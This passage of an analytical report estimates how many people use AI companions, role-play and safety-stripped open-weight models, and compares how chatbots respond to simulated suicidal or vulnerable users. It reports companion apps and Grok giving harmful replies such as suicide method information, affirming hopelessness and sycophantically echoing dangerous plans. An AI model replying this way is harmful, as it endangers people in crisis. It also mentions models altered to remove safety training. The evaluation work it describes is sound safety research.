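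The table shows the monthly worldwide visits that each assumption implies. The first row is a calculation from the paper's other figures.

| Share of assistant visits counted as companionship | Assistants | Dedicated platforms | Total | Assistants' share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4% | 0.16 billion | 0.3 billion | 0.46 billion | 34% |
| 17.3% | 0.8 billion | 0.3 billion | 1.1 billion | 73% |
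| 39.8% | 1.9 billion | 0.3 billion | 2.2 billion | 86% |

The published range of 1.1 to 2.2 billion seems to leave out the lowest assumption, although the range for the assistants' share, 33.9% to 86%, includes it. Qian and colleagues conclude that companionship use of general-purpose tools dominates the market, which is true in the second and third rows but not in the first. OpenAI's data on ChatGPT do not settle the matter, because the assistants' share depends on what counts as companionship. The share is about 63% if companionship means the 11% of use that OpenAI classes as "expressing", but lower than in the first row if it means the 2.3% of messages about relationships, personal reflection, games or role-play.

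Romantic and sexual sites received 44% of UK visits to dedicated platforms, compared with 30% worldwide. Visits to them lasted five minutes on average, compared with six minutes for mixed-use platforms and three and a half for care platforms. The paper's figure for companionship use of assistants is much shorter, between 46 seconds and 1 minute 47 seconds. This looks like an artefact, because the figures come from multiplying an average assistant visit of about four and a half minutes by 17.3% and 39.8%. Someone who confides in ChatGPT may well stay as long as someone on a companion site.

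### Visits and visitors

The number of visits per person varies greatly between types of site. Romantic sites had about 29 million unique visitors a month, who came about three times each, for a total of roughly 87 million visits. Mixed-use platforms had about 13 million, who came about 16 times each, for a total of roughly 208 million. Mixed-use platforms therefore had 70% of the visits to these two types of site but only 31% of the visitors. Visitor numbers are a better measure of how many people a product reaches, and return visits are a better indicator of how attached they are to it.

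Even the number of unique visitors can differ from the number of people. Someone who opens Character.AI on a phone and a laptop can count twice, and someone who tries five romantic sites in an evening may count once on each. The scan could also undercount people, because it covered few mobile apps, as the researchers had only a trial SimilarWeb account. It would miss someone who talks to Replika only through its app.

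Analytics companies also estimate users' age and sex. On 55 of the products, men made up 63% to 77% of users, depending on product type, and people aged 18 to 24 made up nearly 39% of users on mixed-use and romantic platforms. Qian and colleagues suspect that many of these young adults are really children. If so, the sites have more vulnerable users than the age figures suggest, but the data cannot show how many, or whether any of them are depressed or isolated.

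The operators may not know either. Of the 17 most-visited dedicated platforms in the UK, 15 had weak age checks and five had no clear process for reporting content that broke their rules.

The scan is also a poor guide to growth. UK visits to mixed-use platforms were rising by 24.6% a month, which would multiply them fourteenfold in a year, but the estimate rests on a few larger platforms in early 2025. Character.AI later barred teenagers from its chatbots, and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found that smaller developers tried to attract them.

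### Role-play on open-weight models

Website traffic shows which product people visit but not which model it uses. OpenRouter, an intermediary between apps and model providers, records which model is used. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) that passed through the service, focusing on the year to November 2025. By late 2025, open-weight models handled about a third of all tokens, and role-play accounted for about 52% of open-weight tokens. These figures suggest that role-play on open-weight models made up about 17% of OpenRouter's traffic.

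OpenRouter ran a Google text classifier on about 0.25% of prompts and replies. The researchers, who came from OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, saw only the resulting categories, not the conversations. They counted a request as role-play if the classifier labelled it as role-playing games, adult content or certain kinds of creative dialogue. They left requests that fitted no category out of most of their analyses, so the 52% may be a share of categorised tokens only.

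The classifier processed at most the first 1,000 characters of a prompt (fewer than 200 words). Role-play prompts often open with a description of the character, so the classifier could label a conversation from that description alone and miss a later message in which the user talks about suicide.

Proprietary models, such as Claude and GPT, still handled about 42% of role-play tokens in late 2025, down from roughly 70% in May. App operators may have switched to cheaper models without telling their users, or new apps may have started out on open-weight models, so the decline does not show that people left the large labs' models because of safety rules.

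### Tokens, customers and role-play

Token counts exaggerate the number of people who have long conversations. An app typically sends the model the character description and the earlier messages again with every new message. Suppose that the description is 1,000 tokens long and each exchange adds 200 tokens. A conversation of n exchanges then uses:

tokens = 1,000n + 200 × n(n + 1)/2

A conversation of ten exchanges uses 21,000 tokens, while one of a hundred exchanges uses 1.11 million, or 53 times as many. One person who role-plays at length could therefore use more tokens than dozens of people who chat briefly. Apps that drop or summarise old messages limit this effect. Programming requests are longer still, often with more than 20,000 tokens of input, so role-play could make up a larger share of requests than of tokens. It could do so and still involve only a small share of people.

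OpenRouter's customers are also unlike most people who use AI. They include developers and hobbyists who want to choose between hundreds of models, and companies whose apps may each serve thousands of people. People who open ChatGPT or Gemini directly do not appear in the data, nor do people who run a model at home. Aubakirova and colleagues point out that people who host models themselves tend to use small ones, so the use of small models could be growing even while their share on OpenRouter falls.

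The classified sample is even narrower, because it comes from customers who agreed to share data in return for lower prices. If people who role-play for hours are especially keen to save money, the sample would overstate role-play.

Role-play is not a sign of vulnerability or harm either. Nearly 60% of role-play tokens on OpenRouter involved role-playing games, 15.6% fell under resources for writers and 15.4% were adult content. A person playing a fantasy adventure is not at higher risk just because the model plays a character. Someone looking for help with depression might not appear under role-play, because OpenRouter has a separate health category that includes counselling.

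The OpenRouter study also reveals little about models with their safety training removed. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) found only one such model among the 529 that OpenRouter offered in October 2025. People mostly get these models by downloading them.

### Downloads of altered models

Sokhansanj searched Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, and found 8,608 repositories that appeared to hold altered models as of September 2025. A repository is a set of files that usually contains one model. The repositories had 43.1 million recorded downloads in total, not much more than the 38.4 million for one popular unaltered model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Download figures were missing for about a tenth of the repositories. The search terms included "roleplay", so some of the models may have been made for fiction, with their safety training largely intact.

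More recent counts show rapid growth in the number of altered models. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) identified 3,471 original altered models and 8,164 repackaged copies published between January 2024 and early March 2026. About 89 new originals appeared each month until late 2025, and about 338 a month after that. These totals are approximate because an AI model classified the repositories and nobody checked its classifications against human judgements. An NPR story carried by the local radio station WYSU, *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), reports that Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models altered in one particular way, up from about 600 in 2024.

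The number of models can rise tenfold without a tenfold rise in users, because many of the files are copies of one another and a hobbyist can publish a model that nobody else runs. Download counts are a closer measure of use, but they can still overstate or understate the number of users. A company's automated system might download the same model every time it starts a new server, adding thousands to the count without any conversations taking place. The operator of a companion app might download a model once and serve 100,000 people with it.

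The software built around these models gives some idea of what people use them for. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended altered models. General chatbots made up 37% of them, and cybersecurity tools 16%. Only 92 (about 6%) were for sexual role-play or storytelling, and those averaged 3.7 "stars", the bookmarks GitHub users give to projects they like. Most were probably personal or niche projects. But these figures count programs, and one popular chatbot could have more users than all 92 combined.

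### Leaks and exposed servers

People sometimes leave their own AI servers open to the internet by mistake, which gives researchers a rare view of private use. In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) counted exposed servers running Ollama, a popular program for self-hosting models. Over the year to February 2026, they found these servers at 152,137 internet addresses, with 16,059 on the final day. About a quarter of the addresses appeared on only one day. Cloud and hosting companies ran the networks with the most exposed servers, so many of these servers were not home computers. The study did not look at conversations, and a properly secured laptop would not appear in it.

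The security company UpGuard (2025) did see some of the text. In March 2025, it found about 400 exposed servers running a different program, and 117 of them revealed prompts. Fifty of these showed the same stock test question and 44 had no prompt recorded. Only three seemed to be used for sustained conversation, all of it erotic role-play. Over 24 hours, UpGuard recorded 952 different messages from two of these three, covering 108 scenarios, five of which involved fictional children.

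WIRED's *Sex-Fantasy Chatbots Are Leaking a Constant Stream of Explicit Messages* (2025) reports that the leaked messages contained no usernames or personal information, so nobody could tell how many people wrote them or whether the writers were lonely, ill or under age. The character and scenario descriptions ran to hundreds of words, which supports the suspicion that OpenRouter's classifier often processes little else.

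A much larger leak came from Chat & Ask AI, an app that lets people choose between models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In January 2026, 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations* reported that the app had exposed about 300 million messages from more than 25 million users. Some users had asked how to kill themselves painlessly or requested help with a suicide note.

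These examples do not show how common such requests were. The security researcher who found the leak analysed a sample of 60,000 users. If signs of suicidal planning were as common among these users as among ChatGPT's weekly users, about 90 people in the sample would have shown such signs. Using leaked conversations to measure the actual rate would raise ethical problems, since none of the users agreed to it.

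The leak does show that providers can miss people at risk for reasons other than sorting between assistants and companion apps. Chat & Ask AI is sold as a general chatbot, and the 25 million users in its database outnumber the 20 million that Character.AI reported in 2024. A survey about companions could easily overlook it, and some of its users may tell researchers they use ChatGPT.

Leaks from companion sites can identify people more directly, but coverage of them tends to focus on the most shocking content. 404 Media's *Hacked 'AI Girlfriend' Data Shows Prompts Describing Child Sexual Abuse* describes a database stolen from the site Muah.ai that linked prompts to email addresses. Many users had tried to create chatbots that would act out the abuse of children. This is evidence of what some users wanted from the site, but it doesn't establish how many were themselves at risk.

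### Vulnerable people who use local or altered models

None of these sources measures how many users of local or altered models are vulnerable. The study of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI found local or open-source models in 1.3% of posts, about 20 in total. Some people evidently form relationships with such models, but 20 posts cannot show how many do or how they were faring. The evidence in the NPR story is anecdotal and mostly concerns pornography, crime and extremism. One researcher it quotes worries about a hypothetical person with no other social connection whom an altered model encourages "down a darker path".

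Vulnerable users could plausibly be either more or less likely than others to choose open-weight models. Someone who is ashamed of their thoughts, or afraid that a company will call the police, might prefer a model that nobody else can monitor. But setting one up takes a suitable computer and some patience, which a person in crisis may not have. These requirements matter less when somebody else hosts the model. For example, all of Chub AI's models were community fine-tuned, and 10a Labs found 110 applications that connected altered models to the messaging service Telegram. People who use such services may not know that the model has been altered, so they would not mention it in a survey.

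The number of users matters as much as their vulnerability. If 5 million people used local or altered models each week and 1.5% of them showed signs of suicidal planning, ten times the rate on ChatGPT, that would be 75,000 people, compared with OpenAI's estimate of 1.2 million on ChatGPT. For total harm to be equal, each person in the smaller group would have to be 16 times as likely to come to harm from the conversations. With 50 million users, 1.6 times the risk would be enough. Download and server counts cannot be used to determine which number of users is closer to the truth.

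## Tests of AI products with simulated vulnerable users

The amount of harm depends on how many vulnerable people use each product and how the product responds to them. If every chatbot treated people in crisis equally well, sorting would change which company could see the harm, but not how much occurred. Products are hard to compare using data on real users because different kinds of people choose different products. Researchers have therefore used AI models to play the same vulnerable person on several products and compared the replies.

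### How MIRROR-Eval works

*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* is based on a test called MIRROR-Eval, which researchers at Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, developed with the AI safety organisation FAR.AI. Drawing on known risk factors and warning signs for suicide, they wrote six personas: a 13-year-old girl, a 17-year-old boy, a 19-year-old man, a 26-year-old woman, a 42-year-old man and a 68-year-old widow. Each persona had two versions, one with suicidal thoughts but no plan and one with a plan.

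The researchers used Gemma, an open-weight Google model, to simulate the personas in 20-turn conversations with the public versions of four general-purpose assistants, Replika, and three Character.AI characters: a friend, a therapist and a "bully cheerleader". They kept ten conversations for each combination of the six personas, two stages and eight chatbots, for a total of 960.

GPT-5.4 then labelled every reply. Nine kinds of harmful behaviour counted as red flags, including shaming the user, agreeing that their situation is hopeless, claiming to replace professional care, glorifying suicide and giving information about methods. Seven kinds of protective behaviour, such as referring the user to a crisis service, counted as green flags. One reply could receive several flags.

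| Chatbot | Average red flags per conversation | Conversations with five or more |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, bully cheerleader | 17 | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, friend | 16 | 85.0% |
| Character.AI, therapist | 15 | 92.5% |
| Replika | 12 | 76.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 12 | 82.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5 | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 | 10.0% |

The companion apps averaged 15.1 red flags and the assistants 5.0. When a persona had suicidal thoughts but no plan, the companion apps referred it to help in 5.4% of conversations and the assistants in 82.9%. When it had a plan, the figures were 17.9% and 96.7%.

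Replika averaged 6.0 red flags at the earlier stage of the crisis and 18.0 at the later stage, when the persona had a plan, while GPT-5.5's average fell from 3.0 to 1.3. Testing only the earlier stage would have shown twice as many flags on Replika as on GPT-5.5, and testing only the later stage would have shown 14 times as many.

Recognising a crisis did not guarantee a safe response. Grok recognised the risk in 85% of conversations, but more than 80% of its conversations contained at least five red flags. A provider that checked only whether its model recognised suicidal users could wrongly conclude that the model was safe.

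Six experts reviewed the rubric's 24 definitions, and at least 80% of the experts agreed with 22 of them. They did not check whether GPT-5.4 applied the definitions correctly. The researchers acknowledge that using a single judge might favour some companies' models. GPT-5.4 rated Claude Sonnet 5 slightly better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so bias towards OpenAI's models cannot explain the whole ranking.

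All six personas lived in Singapore and used some Singlish, a local variety of English. Models trained mainly for American or European users might misread some of what they wrote. The scores could therefore be different for a teenager in Ohio, and the difference might vary by product.

### Differences among mainstream assistants

Grok had as many red flags as Replika, although it is a mainstream product. It reached 17.8% of the US chatbot market in January 2026, according to a Reuters report cited in the MIRROR-Eval paper. The other three assistants averaged about 2.7 flags. The companion apps averaged three times as many flags as the assistants with Grok included, and almost six times as many without it.

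If a restriction on ChatGPT led someone to switch to Grok, the replies they received in a crisis could worsen about as much as if they had switched to Replika. Someone who left Grok for Replika might notice little change. Counting how many people move from assistants to companion apps would therefore miss the switch from ChatGPT to Grok and exaggerate the importance of the switch from Grok to Replika.

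A separate test also found large differences between the big labs' models. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou et al., 2026) tested nine models in 810 conversations with simulated users who showed signs of depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment. Each user had an aim, such as getting the chatbot to confirm a false belief or approve a risky action. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average score for concerning behaviour, 1.02 on a scale from 1 to 10. GPT-5 came next at 3.02, and Grok 4 had the highest score. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for Grok. Scores were highest when the user had signs of psychosis or mania, which MIRROR-Eval did not cover.

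Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model, behaved in a concerning way in most scenarios. When someone runs it at home, no company adds further safeguards. But this is one fairly old model, and the test did not include any models whose safety training had been removed.

Anthropic's models played the users and judged the replies, which could have favored Claude. To check, the researchers used GPT-5 for both roles and retested Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its score rose to 1.9, still below the 3.02 that GPT-5 had received in the original test. However, they did not retest the other eight models, so the comparison mixes scores from two judges.

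Ratings of a sample of exchanges by 27 clinicians provided a better check. Their ratings correlated with the model's at 0.49, compared with 0.41 between pairs of clinicians. The model therefore agreed with clinicians about as well as they agreed with each other, but clinicians often disagreed about which replies were concerning.

The simulated users also tried to make the chatbots fail, and a conversation ended once the simulator judged that it had succeeded. The scores therefore measure how models behave under that pressure, not how often they fail in ordinary use. Weilnhammer and colleagues tested the models through an API, without the extra safeguards or memory that a consumer product may have.

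Common Sense Media's ratings of mainstream assistants vary similarly. *Youth AI Safety Institute*, the organization's web page introducing its testing institute, lists Claude as a moderate risk, ChatGPT 5 as a high risk and Grok as an unacceptable risk. These ratings cover much more than crisis conversations.

### Red flags and actual harm

MIRROR-Eval found a three-to-one ratio of red flags, not of harm, so rates in that ratio cannot replace the invented harm rates in the earlier worked example.

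One reason is that the total gives every flag the same weight. When personas had suicidal thoughts but no plan, the assistants received slightly more flags than the companion apps for presenting themselves as better than human company or discouraging contact with other people (about 2.4 per conversation versus 2.1). When personas had a plan, the companion apps received more than six times as many flags as the assistants for giving information about methods. The ratio could therefore be below one or above six, depending on which behaviour does the most damage.

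The ratio also varied between personas. Companion apps had about 1.5 times as many flags as assistants for the 13-year-old girl with suicidal thoughts, and about 4.5 times as many for the 42-year-old man with a plan. The overall figure weights all six personas equally, but real users are not divided equally among them.

Harm also does not necessarily rise in proportion to the number of flags. Suppose each flag independently had a 20% chance of causing harm. A conversation with five flags would then have a 67% chance of causing harm (1 − 0.8⁵), and one with 15 flags a 96% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁵). Three times as many flags would mean only 1.4 times as much risk. If harm instead occurred only after ten flags, the conversation with five would cause none.

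Even a perfect measure of the danger of each conversation would leave out how often such conversations happen:

harm rate = share of vulnerable users who have a crisis conversation × share of those users who are harmed by it

If crisis conversations were three times as dangerous on companion apps, and vulnerable users were also three times as likely to have them there, the harm rate would be nine times as high. If vulnerable users were only a third as likely to have them there, the harm rates would be equal.

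Finally, the simulated users could not be harmed, so MIRROR-Eval could not observe how the replies would affect a real person, who might stop reading, call a friend or find comfort in a reply that the judge flagged. It does provide good evidence that companion apps reply worse than assistants, because they received more red flags for every persona at both stages. A person in a suicidal crisis probably gets worse replies from Character.AI or Replika than from GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5.

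### Other risks on Replika and Character.AI

Companion users face other risks besides suicide. In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Juneja and Lomidze (2026) created nine personas. Eight were men and women with depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder or an eating disorder, and the ninth was a man from the misogynistic "incel" community. A clinical psychologist reviewed the persona descriptions.

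A Gemini model played each persona on a paid Replika account set to act as a boyfriend or girlfriend. A second model checked that each message stayed in character before it was sent. The persona first made small talk for 40 exchanges, so that Replika would not treat it as a new user, and then raised risky subjects. GPT-5 classified 15.2% of 1,674 replies as harmful, although the published breakdown by persona implies 14.2%.

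Most of the harmful replies were friendly. About 91% of Replika's replies supported or echoed what the persona had said, and only 1.4% refused or set a boundary. Such supportive replies were usually harmless, but when a persona expressed an intention to do something dangerous, 72% of them were harmful. Replies to personas with eating disorders were most often classified as harmful, at 26.6%.

The researchers also labelled 250 exchanges themselves and agreed with GPT-5 on 86.8% of them. If about 15% of those replies were harmful, a classifier that called every reply harmless would have agreed with the researchers almost as often, about 85% of the time, so the 15.2% figure could be quite inaccurate.

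Juneja and Lomidze's results for suicide are very different from MIRROR-Eval's. GPT-5 classified none of Replika's replies as harmful in their scenario about active suicidal thoughts, but Replika averaged 18 red flags per conversation with MIRROR-Eval's personas who had a plan. This may be partly because Juneja and Lomidze had only about 30 replies for this scenario and gave each a single yes-or-no label. Replika may also have changed between the tests, or may respond differently to a persona who describes a plan.

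Juneja and Lomidze repeated their test on Character.AI and found that 35.7% of replies were harmful, more than twice Replika's rate. MIRROR-Eval also found more red flags on Character.AI, but the gap was much smaller. Juneja and Lomidze did not test any general-purpose assistants, so their results cannot show whether companion apps are worse than ChatGPT.

### Replies to real people

Simulated users may not write or react as real people do. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead analysed real conversations. Character.AI and Replika users donated 145 of the transcripts, and another 386 came from a study in which 110 people talked weekly for four weeks to a chatbot built on GPT-4.1.

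A model labelled each user message by the kind of vulnerability it showed (such as distress or a request for help) and each chatbot reply by type (such as advice, reassurance or a follow-up question). The researchers then used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a system's preferences from its choices, to estimate how likely each chatbot was to give each type of reply to each kind of message. Simple counts of the replies fitted the data about equally well.

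When users described inner distress, GPT-4.1 was 25 percentage points more likely than Character.AI to offer practical advice, and 30 points more likely than Replika. Replika mostly asked questions, and Character.AI had no dominant type of reply. When users asked for help, the three did not differ significantly.

None of these differences in style is clearly a difference in safety. Practical advice could help one distressed person and make another feel dismissed. Self-selection could also explain some of the differences, because the companion users chose which conversations to donate, while the GPT-4.1 users were taking part in an experiment.

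The study's main advantage is that it followed people for several weeks. Over that time, GPT-4.1 became less likely to ask distressed users a follow-up question and more likely to set boundaries or refer them elsewhere. For inner distress, the likelihood of a follow-up question fell by about 8 percentage points a week. A test of one 20-turn conversation would miss a change like this.

### ChatGPT for Teens

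On 18 August 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a group of settings and safeguards that it turns on for accounts it knows or suspects belong to people aged 13 to 17. *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), by Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18. The institute's testers had sent more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch and half after.

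Three psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of the institute's mental health prompts called for a referral to a crisis or medical resource. The table shows how ChatGPT responded to these prompts on accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

| Content of the reply | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the user to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
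| Gave a hotline, a professional or a general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the user to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Asked a question | Nearly all | 13% |

ChatGPT therefore gave no such resource in about a quarter of cases, only slightly more often than before the launch. The fall from 77% to 74% was about six prompts and could be due to chance. The fall in hotline referrals was larger, and most of it came from prompts about depression, mood, mania and psychosis. For suicide and self-harm, ChatGPT gave some kind of resource 88% of the time in both rounds. The institute's clinical reviewers thought much of the advice was sound and some of it had improved.

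The testers also created more than a dozen new teenage accounts, linked them to parents' accounts, and discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour. None of these new accounts produced an alert to a parent. Two accounts that testers had used for weeks produced four alerts in total.

OpenAI disputes these findings. It says much of the alert testing took place before the accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours (Fried, *Not safe for kids*, 2026). The institute's director, Tom Siegel, told NPR that several accounts had been linked for long enough and still produced no alerts (*ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards*, 2026). The institute has not said how many, so the failure rate for properly linked accounts is unclear. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) notes that OpenAI is one of Common Sense Media's funders.

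They also disagree about teenagers who register as adults. For seven days, testers used accounts registered to 19-year-olds but said they were 13, and ChatGPT never switched them to the teen version. OpenAI told Fried that its system can take up to two weeks to estimate someone's age and that it adds some protections in the meantime. The test was too short to show that the system would never have switched them, but a teenager in crisis could have many conversations in two weeks.

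An update to the underlying model could also have caused some of the differences the institute found after the launch, because it ran its two rounds one after the other. Companies often make a similar objection to older tests. When Common Sense Media (2025) judged ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI unsafe for supporting teenagers' mental health, Meta told Education Week that the testing predated important safety updates. MIRROR-Eval's results likewise describe products as they were between May and July 2026, and companion apps can change their models without announcing it.

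OpenAI also told Fried that its own, larger data showed ChatGPT displaying hotline information to under-18s more often during the test period. The institute's finding could still be correct, because more teenagers may have been in crisis or ChatGPT may have shown hotlines to more people who did not need them. In the institute's tests, ChatGPT offered a crisis resource in response to 27 of 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, none of which called for one. OpenAI would have to publish the share of teenagers' crisis conversations in which ChatGPT gave a hotline, before and after the launch, to settle the question.

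## What users did when a product was restricted or withdrawn

If chatbots differ this much in how they respond to a person in crisis, the effect of restricting one depends on what its users do next. Do and colleagues studied 30 changes and closures between February 2023 and May 2026. Safety or regulation was a reason for 15, commercial or organisational trouble for 11 and ordinary product development for five (one had two reasons). These events are natural experiments because many people lose the same thing on the same day, whether or not their own lives have changed. But researchers have mostly recorded how users felt about the loss rather than where they went.

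### Replika and Soulmate

In February 2023, Replika removed erotic role-play without warning users, after Italy's data protection authority had taken action against the app. Users could still talk to their companions, but some concluded that these were no longer the same entities, according to earlier research summarised in *When AI Companions Disappear* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Do and colleagues cite the same line of research as evidence that users mourned and had worse mental health.

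Soulmate, another companion app, shut down after about a week's notice. Jaime Banks collected written responses from 58 users around that time. Most described a complex emotional loss, often as a literal or metaphorical death, and many tried to recreate their companion on another platform. This is direct evidence of displacement, but people who volunteer to write about losing a companion are probably more attached than the average user, so the responses cannot be used to estimate what share of Soulmate's users rebuilt their companions rather than stopping.

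### Distress in the first two weeks

Do and colleagues tested whether such reactions were typical. For 19 of their 30 events, they had a clear date and enough posts from Reddit forums devoted to the product. They ran classifiers on 7.1 million posts and comments written between 90 days before each event and 14 days after it. To account for wider trends, they used forums on films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa as controls, since the events should not have affected them.

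After an average event, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10.1%, stress by 5.8% and suicidal thoughts by 11.5%. If 1% of posts had expressed suicidal thoughts before, an 11.5% rise in the odds would mean about one extra such post in every 900. That estimate is uncertain, with a 95% interval from a 1% fall to a 25% rise.

Events that removed or severely limited something users relied on for the relationship had worse effects. The odds of suicidal expression rose by about 46% after these events, relative to the change after other events. Loneliness rose more when the company offered no practical help, such as a way to export chats. With only 19 events, a few unusual ones could have produced either result. The average may also exaggerate the effect of an ordinary product change, because Do and colleagues generally included an event only if users had visibly objected to it or lost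 access.

The rise in stress faded by about 0.4% a day, a rate at which it would disappear after roughly 15 days. However, stress on a forum can fall because members feel better or because the most upset members have left for another product. The study did not follow individuals, so it cannot distinguish between the two.

### Character.AI's ban on under-18s

On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November. The decision followed lawsuits by the families of teenagers who had died or become seriously unwell (Bloomberg Government, *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*, 2025). In the meantime, the company limited these users to two hours a day. According to Jones's *Teens are upset that they can't speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore*, the company let some of the heaviest users keep an hour a day with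 their existing characters for several more weeks.

The number of teenagers affected by the ban is unclear. *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats* (Rijo, 2026) reports that state officials counted 2.1 million US accounts whose holders had declared themselves under 18. That count leaves out teenagers who lied about their age but includes abandoned accounts. There were more than 21 million US accounts in total, but Similarweb estimated that the website had only 1.7 million unique US visitors a month shortly before the ban. If declared minors were as likely to visit the website as other account holders, about 170,000 of them did so each month, plus an unknown number who used only the app.

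The ban also left some of them with a lot of time to fill. Jones reports that US visitors came to the site an average of 26 times a month and stayed for 18 minutes each time, or nearly eight hours in total. Visitors to ChatGPT's website spent about an hour and 20 minutes a month on it. Similarweb does not publish separate figures for under-18s.

Nobody appears to have published how many of these teenagers moved to another product, evaded the age checks or stopped, but there is some evidence that each happened.

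Small companies tried to recruit users who left Character.AI. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found Reddit threads full of teenagers asking for alternatives, and developers advertising to them. Dennis Colley, who launched the platform HereHaven in January 2026, said he was "totally trying to capitalise" on the departures and that his core users were roughly 16 to 25 years old. Minh Luong, who built OpenCharacter, said users arrived from Character.AI communities "almost immediately". He gained his first 10,000 users by commenting on Reddit and paying a few TikTok influencers, and the platform now has 100,000.

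The Bureau does not say when OpenCharacter gained its users, so some may have joined before the ban. Many were probably adults. If all 100,000 had been American teenagers leaving Character.AI, they would equal less than 5% of the declared under-18 accounts but more than half of the estimated 170,000 monthly visitors. Other newcomers attracted few users. Seewa AI, which launched in March, had nearly 400 when the Bureau spoke to its only developer, Noé Campo, although he kept a list of more than 40 Reddit pages where he could promote it.

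Many of the platforms the Bureau reviewed only asked users to tick a box to confirm their age. OpenCharacter let users connect models with their safety training removed. Both Luong and Campo could read users' private chats, even though Seewa AI told users that conversations were encrypted. A teenager who moves to such a site therefore still leaves a record, but the only person able to notice a crisis may be a developer working alone.

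Other teenagers could have stayed by claiming to be adults. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people's use of Character.AI, notes that they could easily sign up with a false age. The company had previously given users who said they were teenagers a version with tighter limits on romantic and mature content. A 16-year-old who now passes as 19 may get the adult version instead, and the company would no longer count them as under 18.

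Some people stopped using the product. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, one user describes quitting a companion app that had asked for a face scan, because they feared being hacked or identified. Others said that age restrictions had taken away something that helped them cope. They wanted the apps to block sexual content without removing emotional and creative support.

The Australian survey of children took place about three months after the ban. Around half of the children who had ever tried a companion app had not used one in the previous four weeks, but a single survey cannot show how many stopped because of the ban and how many had already lost interest.

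### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o, a model known for its warmth and readiness to agree, when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Users protested, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying customers. It then retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, two weeks after announcing the date. According to OpenAI (2026), only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day.

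*Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) estimates that the 0.1% was about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. If it was a share of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users instead, it would be about 800,000 people.

Attached users who announced that they were leaving mostly recommended another mainstream assistant. PC Gamer's *People with AI partners are looking for a 'new home'* (2026) found that Claude was the usual choice. The owner of one account, Code and Chaos, had moved an AI boyfriend to Claude after the first removal and published instructions for others. The move required a $17-a-month subscription and a separate voice service connected through Telegram. Many of the account owners PC Gamer found were also selling subscriptions or books, so they may have been unusually keen to publicise a dramatic move.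 PC Gamer's sample would also have missed people who quietly switched to GPT-5.2 or cancelled.

Other users tried to build their own version of GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, where the model was still available. OpenAI would still handle their conversations after they left ChatGPT, but as API traffic under different storage rules. Running a model at home was harder because, according to PC Gamer, it takes a lot of computing power and limits how much of a conversation the model can use.

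These moves could make OpenAI's figures look better without anyone becoming less attached to an AI. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 1.2 million people a week showed heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. That number would have fallen by about 8% if 100,000 attached GPT-4o users had left, and by two-thirds if 800,000 had. Some of those people would then appear in Anthropic's data.

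They might also be safer there. In the MIRROR-Eval tests with simulated suicidal users, Claude received the fewest red flags of any product, although the researchers did not test GPT-4o. A withdrawal can therefore move people to a more cautious product, whereas the Bureau found the opposite after Character.AI's ban.

### New rules for every provider in China

Users have fewer alternatives when a restriction covers a whole country. In April 2026, five Chinese state agencies issued rules for services that simulate a human personality. The rules, which took effect on 15 July, prohibit companies from inducing emotional dependence and from offering minors virtual partners or relatives. Several large providers restricted or shut down the characters that users had created, while others made smaller changes.

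Yuan and colleagues studied 89 posts about the transition and more than 3,400 comments and replies on the social network RedNote. Some users kept their original companion, some moved or rebuilt it, and some decided not to invest any more in the relationship. Those who switched to another provider in China could not rule out that it would make the same changes. A local model offered more control, but not everyone had the equipment or skill to run one.

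Users who saved their chat history did not necessarily get their companion back, because a new model might not use the shared memories or speak in the familiar way. Moving to another app is therefore less attractive than one might expect from the number of alternatives. The researchers looked for the range of responses and did not measure how common each one was, so the posts do not show whether most users moved or gave up.

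### The sale of Character.AI

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company warned that it would wind the platform down unless someone made an offer that kept it running. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company told the court its business would have been unsustainable even without its legal costs.

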